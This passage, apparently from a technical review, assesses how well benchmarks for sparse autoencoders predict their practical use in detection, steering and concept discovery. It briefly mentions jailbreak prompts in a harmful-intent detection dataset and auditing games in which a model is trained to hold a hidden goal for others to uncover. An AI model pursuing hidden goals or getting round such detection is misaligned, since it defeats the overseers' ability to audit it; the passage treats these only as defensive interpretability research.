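Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. The other measure is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature. The two scores can differ. For example, a latent that points exactly along a feature but is active twice as often as it should be has a cosine similarity of 1, but a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of only 0.67.

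Even on this artificial data, where every feature is a direction, the best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the labels. Researchers find a similar gap between SAE latents and probes in real models, which gives some support to using the artificial data as a stand-in.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data, each with 4,096 latents, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. In the SCR version, for example, a biased probe learns two planted features that always occur together, and the test removes the latents most associated with one of them. This table gives the rank correlation between each score and the two ground-truth measures. For the sparse probing scores in the table, the task is to detect whether a combination of two or three features is active.

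| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, but it barely distinguishes between SAEs once they are reasonably good. With 16 latents and single features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

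TPP with 10 latents was uncorrelated with MCC and negatively correlated with F1. Its correlation with MCC was even higher (0.42) when the test used rare features that the SAEs were too small to have latents for. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features rather than how well it separates them.

SCR with 10 latents correlates with the truth about as well as sparse probing with one. But when Chanin included a perfect dictionary, whose latents were the 4,096 most common planted features with exactly the right activations, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

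The fixed number of ablations may explain this. A perfect dictionary has one latent for each planted feature, so a test that removes ten latents to delete one feature must also remove nine that stand for something else. A worse SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents wouldn't have this disadvantage. The same effect could make the correlation negative when the test removes hundreds of latents. In real text, a concept such as gender probably involves many features, so removing ten or twenty latents may be more appropriate. A version of SCR that chose the number of latents to suit each concept might work better, but the audit didn't test one.

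RAVEL can't be checked this way because it needs a language model that answers questions about cities and people. The audit shows that its Disentangle score is repeatable and rises with training, but not that a higher score means a more accurate dictionary.

### How far the audit's results extend

The conclusions about validity depend partly on how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the data. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the data, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. The correlation between SCR with 10 latents and MCC was 0.30, −0.10 and 0.90 respectively. The audit presents this range as evidence that SCR is unreliable, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from one random set of tasks and is a rank correlation over only five trained SAEs, which makes it very imprecise. TPP looked better on the variants, with correlations of 0.65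 to 0.77, but those figures include deliberately broken SAEs and the perfect dictionary, which are easier to rank.

The results also depend on how the SAEs are set up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best. But Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark, with an L0 of 20, and Matryoshka SAEs did worst. The average similarity to the true features was 0.31 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.64 for TopK. The studies measured similarity differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka training to keep more latents in use.

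The training experiments used only Gemma-2-2B, with one seed for the four long runs and three for each Matryoshka variant. A mistake in running SAEBench probably doesn't explain the results, because nearly all of the audit's average scores for one SAE were within 0.012 of the published ones.

SAEBench's other authors don't appear to have published a reply. Karvonen and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that some scores were noisy, and advised comparing designs at several values of L0. The consistent 30–40% lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR is too large to be noise from repeating the evaluation, but it doesn't show that SCR measures what it should. The absorption results are better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because absorption is a specific fault that researchers can confirm by looking at individual words.

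Researchers have continued to use SCR and TPP. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), an August study of SAEs in language models with some weights removed, presents a higher TPP score as the sign of a better SAE. In November, Gupte and colleagues reported both scores with between 2 and 100 latents removed. The upper end of that range includes settings where SCR was negatively correlated with the planted truth and TPP fell during training.

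### Random models and random dictionaries

Benchmark scores need a baseline that has learned nothing, such as a randomised language model. Karvonen and colleagues randomised Pythia-1B and found higher TPP scores on the random version than on the trained one. This makes TPP unsuitable for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether TPP can compare two SAEs trained on the same model.

The other option is to damage or randomise the SAE. Chanin did this to the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents in two ways. Shuffling the decoder makes each latent write another latent's direction. Replacing all the weights with random ones, while keeping L0 the same, removes everything the SAE has learned. These are the results on a reduced set of tasks, with five latents for probing and ten for TPP and SCR:

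| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | TPP | SCR | RAVEL Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

The probing tests don't detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the latents' activations. An SAE could therefore score well on sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit, and still be useless for editing. SCR and RAVEL detect both kinds of damage. Chanin counts TPP as detecting both too, but that result is less certain because the original score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

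Korznikov and colleagues used subtler controls, in which part of the SAE is random and the rest trains normally. They compared three kinds of control with ordinary SAEs:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, as in the control for indirect object identification.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the decoder and the activation thresholds are learned.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

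The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens and have about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. The frozen-decoder scores come from the version whose random directions follow the overall pattern of variation in real activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL Disentangle |
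|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches the fully trained SAE on every test. They conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, but these figures use whichever control did best on each test. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on RAVEL but does clearly worse on probing. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but does much worse on RAVEL.

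The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can move part of the way toward a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of being within the allowed distance of any particular true feature. But a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ along a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Their results with stricter limits show how the scores change with this freedom. The frozen decoder in this comparison starts from uniformly random directions, as the soft-frozen ones do.

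| Minimum similarity to the starting point | Largest learned component | Probing, one latent | RAVEL Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

With no learning in the decoder, the RAVEL score is only slightly above the roughly 0.5 that an edit can score by changing nothing. A small learned component accounts for most of the improvement. So RAVEL scores are higher for learned directions, but they don't separate a direction that is partly right from one that is completely right. Scores varied enough across seeds (a standard deviation of 0.049 for the trained SAEs) that the order of the last three rows means little.

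RAVEL comparisons at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B are less informative. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, and the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52. All of these are close to the score for doing nothing, so the gaps may be small only because neither kind of SAE could edit the attributes at those layers. They don't show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

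Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and controls. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of the 30 for one-latent probing and in 20 of the 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds in each group, the remaining comparisons can't establish that trained SAEs and controls performed equally well.

The controls are still useful for judging how much of a score comes from learning. In one-latent probing, the frozen decoder scores 0.692, while Karvonen and colleagues measured 0.65 for single coordinates. More than half of the trained SAE's advantage over coordinates therefore doesn't require learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE design, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each test.

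Random baselines can also expose problems with measures of agreement between SAEs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares the similarity of SAEs trained from different seeds with the similarity expected between random dictionaries. After short training on a limited set of stored activations, reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving, but the decoders' similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value.

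## What the scores say about practical use

Known-attribute tests matched later practical comparisons fairly well for concepts that people can name in advance. In both, methods that use labels usually detect and control a concept better than SAE latents. The tests are much less informative about whether SAEs can find problems that nobody has thought to look for, which is now the main argument for using them.

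### How the tests differ from ordinary use

Most tests of control, including RAVEL and indirect object identification, use templated prompts, but users write whatever they like. A latent that works on one kind of text can fail on another. For example, the "living room" latent was never active on the French phrase. Scores on templates therefore probably overstate how well the same latents would work on text that users write.

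The tests also cover a tiny part of each dictionary. The SAEBench version of RAVEL has six attributes, and the larger probing benchmark has 113 tasks. Even if each probing task used five latents that no other task used, the total would be 565, less than 1% of an SAE with 65,000 latents. The tasks also aren't a random sample of what the model represents, because researchers chose concepts that already had labelled datasets, so a good average score on them isn't a reliable estimate for the other latents.

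Researchers usually rely on labels to choose the latents as well. Someone investigating strange behaviour in a model has no labels for its cause, so they would have to choose latents by reading their descriptions.

Most of the tested models have no more than about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. GPT-4, on which Gao and colleagues ran 61 classification tasks, is an exception. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* still used Gemma-2-2B for its 113 probing tasks.

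### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests hundreds of concepts in open text, rather than a few attributes in templates. It covers two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept has a latent that is supposed to represent it.

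For detection, a language model wrote the positive examples, which were responses that included the concept. The negative examples came from the model under study. The test set also had hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept "river banks", a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

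For steering, Wu and colleagues added a direction $w$ to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions:

$$a_{\text{steered}} = a + \alpha w$$

A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any scale makes the score zero. This penalises steering so strong that it inserts the concept but ruins the answer. For each concept, the strength $\alpha$ was chosen using five instructions and the score was measured on another five.

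These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from labelled examples. The direction is trained both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. The difference in means needs no training beyond averaging, and neither does the mean feature dictionary for indirect object identification.

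In the two SAE rows, choosing a latent with labels rather than by its description closes 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the difference in means. So the dictionary usually contained a decent detector, but the descriptions often failed to identify it. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A known-attribute test that selects latents with labels doesn't measure this problem.

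The detection task was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost the same as the best labelled latent, probably because the generated texts contained telltale words.

Detection became much harder when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of texts contained the concept. The F1 of latents chosen by description fell from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32, and the F1 of linear probes fell from about 0.91 to 0.68–0.73. When a concept is this rare, wrongly flagging 1% of the other texts produces about as many false alarms as there are real cases. Many known-attribute tests use balanced test sets, so their scores don't reflect this difficulty.

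Using labels did not consistently improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents, and Guo and colleagues' ablations showed the same mismatch between prediction and control. Latents chosen with labels also steered slightly worse than those chosen by description. Even the difference in means beat the SAE on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat the SAE on 94.5%.

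AxBench also tested two model sizes. From the 2B to the 9B model, the average detection score fell from about 0.75 to 0.65 when latents were chosen from their descriptions, but stayed at 0.92 when they were chosen with labels. The larger model's latents were apparently no worse at detection, but their descriptions were less useful for choosing among them. Steering scores for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while those for SAEs stayed near 0.16, so SAEs fell further behind. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

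### Choosing latents that steer well

Several later papers argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that affect the output, and finds that few do both. With latents filtered by their effect on the output, SAEs scored highest among methods that edit activations at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which chooses a steering strength for each latent, also reports that SAEs can beat simple baselines.

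These gains depend partly on which concepts remain after filtering. *From Input to Output* (2026) plots the average steering score against the fraction of 500 concept–latent pairs that a filter keeps. Unfiltered latents scored 0.140 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A filter that combines descriptions of what activates a latent with descriptions of its effects had an area under this curve 23.2% above the unfiltered baseline and 30.5% above the filter based on output alone. These figures imply that the output-only filter's area was about 6% below the unfiltered baseline. A filter may find latents that steer well, but someone who needs to control a particular concept can't drop it because its latent steers badly.

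Some of the same work addresses whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their automated interpretability scores from SAEBench with their steering scores from AxBench. The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steered better is

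$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.298}{2} \approx 65\%$$

which is better than a coin toss but not a safe basis for choosing an SAE. The relation was strongest for SAEs with an L0 of about 50 ($\tau = 0.54$) and absent or negative above 500.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. They conclude that interpretability no longer predicts usefulness once the best latents are selected. However, the correlation they report (−0.07) is between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score, not the final score. SAEs that start with higher scores have less room for a large percentage improvement, so the correlation is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems.

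Automated interpretability isn't a known-attribute test, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of RAVEL or sae-probes scores. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether raising a known-attribute score makes an SAE more useful.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

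The probes were trained on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocuous requests absent from the training data.

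An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents worked well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

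The SAE had also lost relevant information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the full reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. A benchmark whose test prompts resemble its training prompts could therefore miss most of this loss.

Smith and colleagues don't claim to know why the SAE probes failed. Even if the SAE has found the right concepts, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of them. Alternatively, the SAE may lack some of the necessary latents, or it may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as the real signal. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

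The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for now. It considered its own result disappointing but not enough on its own to justify the change, so it also drew on negative results from AxBench, from Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study and from an attempt to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find realistic tasks where they beat simple methods. They still recommended keeping SAEs as a tool for investigating unexplained failures and welcomed research into the method's specific flaws.

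### Agreement with the earlier tests

Known-attribute tests had given similar results before either of these comparisons appeared. In 2024, supervised dictionaries gave much better control than SAEs trained on web text on indirect object identification, and SAEs scored well below distributed alignment search (DAS) on RAVEL. *MIB* later found the same gap between SAEs and DAS on other tasks.

SAE latents beat single coordinates at probing but lost to logistic regression on the full activation, so the choice of baseline determined how clearly the scores showed that an SAE might not be useful in practice. Anyone using known-attribute scores to decide whether an SAE will be useful needs to compare it with the method they would otherwise use, not just with another SAE.

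The agreement is reassuring about open text and a wider range of concepts, but it doesn't cover every practical use, because AxBench and the harmful-intent study also start with a named concept and labelled examples of it.

### Discovering concepts without labels

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Detection and steering start with a concept, such as "harmful intent", whereas in discovery researchers start with a question, such as which properties of a headline attract clicks, and look for the concept that answers it. A supervised probe for "surprise" doesn't help someone who hasn't thought of surprise as a possible answer.

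There are good reasons to expect SAEs to do worse than other methods on known concepts. A supervised method can optimise for the concept directly, while an SAE learns its dictionary before anyone specifies a concept. An SAE also computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information than the activation does. For steering, prompting is a particularly strong competitor because developers have already trained chat models to follow instructions.

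An SAE helps with discovery because it turns an unlimited set of possible concepts into a finite list that a researcher can rank and inspect. In a study that Peng and colleagues describe, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and used a language model to describe them. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without an SAE. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The study is good evidence for this use, though Movva is also an author of the position paper.

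Their other main example comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, which the researchers then confirmed with interventions. They would have had difficulty preparing a labelled dataset for this behaviour without first suspecting it.

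A latent can also be useful for discovery even if it makes too many errors to be a good detector. Suppose a latent for surprise is active on only 30% of surprising headlines. A detector based on it would miss the other 70%. But if the latent still ranks among the best predictors of clicks, a researcher can read its description, ask a language model to label every headline for surprise, and use those labels instead of the latent to test whether surprise predicts clicks.

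This check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. For example, because of feature occlusion, the SAEs for one attention head in GPT-2 Small missed most of the subject names, and verifying the latents they did find wouldn't have revealed this. It may be harmless to miss one of several reasons for clicks, but not to miss a model's hidden goal in a safety audit.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also match SAEs at discovering accidental patterns and bad labels in datasets. One method is to train an ordinary probe to separate two groups of texts, then read the texts that activate it most. This requires labels for the groups but not for the accidental pattern. How to use the method is less obvious when there aren't two groups to compare, as in the rhyming example.

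The distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't explain all the poor results, either. It can't explain why SAE latents gave no better control than plain coordinates in *MIB*, where both methods used the same labels.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem, and they don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive at it. Their argument shows that SAEs could lose to supervised methods and still be useful for discovery, but the evidence that they are useful has to come from discovery tasks.

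### A test with hidden labels

Known attributes could provide that evidence if the investigator didn't have the labels until scoring. A test could work as follows:

1. An experimenter prepares models or datasets with a known but hidden property, such as a classifier that relies on gender.
2. An investigator receives the SAE, descriptions of its latents and the data, but no labels for the hidden property.
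3. The investigator submits a short ranked list of suspected properties.
4. The experimenter reveals the labels and counts the hidden properties on the list and the false suspicions.
5. Other investigators repeat the task with an SAE that has random decoder directions, with an ordinary probe and the texts that activate it most, or with a language model that only reads the data.

The comparison in step 5 is essential because a good investigator might find the hidden property without an SAE. The properties would have to be new, because a language model acting as investigator may already know that gender is the usual problem in the Bias in Bios dataset. The test would also need many cases. If investigators found 14 of 20 hidden properties with an SAE and 12 of a separate 20 without one, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15 points.

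SHIFT comes close to this design because the person who judged the latents had no gender labels. But that person knew which concept to keep, and nobody attempted the same task without access to the model's internals.

Smith and colleagues had a similar success by accident. While examining the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have partly learned to detect punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before their main comparison, in which a linear probe outperformed the SAE. The case shows that an SAE can help clean a dataset by revealing an unexpected pattern, but it doesn't show how many other patterns the SAE missed.

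A more ambitious version is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to discover that goal. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists such games among the open problems that its SAEs might help with.

### What laboratories report about large dictionaries

The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries cover every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the widest have about a million latents. Google DeepMind announced them in December 2025 (*Gemma Scope 2*), nine months after the team decided to move away from fundamental SAE research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes them as a tool for the wider research community.

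McDougall and colleagues evaluated the SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, how often their latents are active, and how accurately a language model can describe those latents. They didn't test the SAEs on known attributes. They note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they list comparing SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks as another open problem.

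Known-attribute research did influence how McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs. They used a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it reduces feature absorption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page states that Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. This is plausible given the results on Gemma-2-2B, but McDougall and colleagues don't report testing it on Gemma 3.

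*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release from the team behind the Qwen models, describes SAEs for seven models. The largest has 27 billion parameters, or 35 billion if we include designs that use only some of their parameters for each token. The release also includes a practical test with labels, in which the team used latents to detect toxic text. The team selected the latents that were active on many more toxic than clean examples, then classified a new text as toxic if any of those latents was active on any token.

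This simple rule had an F1 above 0.90 on English text. With a tenth of the 4,000 labelled examples per language, it kept about 99% of its performance across 13 languages. Latents chosen on English transferred well to Russian and French but less well to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The toxicity experiments don't include a linear probe trained on the same examples, so we can't tell whether the SAE was the better choice. The experiments also used the models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, not the largest ones.

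The same team also used SAEs to look for gaps in a model's safety training data. It identified safety-related latents that were never active on a sample of the data, then generated new examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary safety examples did nearly as well as one trained on 120,000 ordinary examples, which handled 78.75% of harmful and harmless requests correctly. A model trained on 8,000 ordinary examples handled 71.75% correctly. The new examples also activated 99.74% of the target latents, but the team had kept only examples that activated their targets, so the training results are better evidence that the latents had exposed real gaps in the data.
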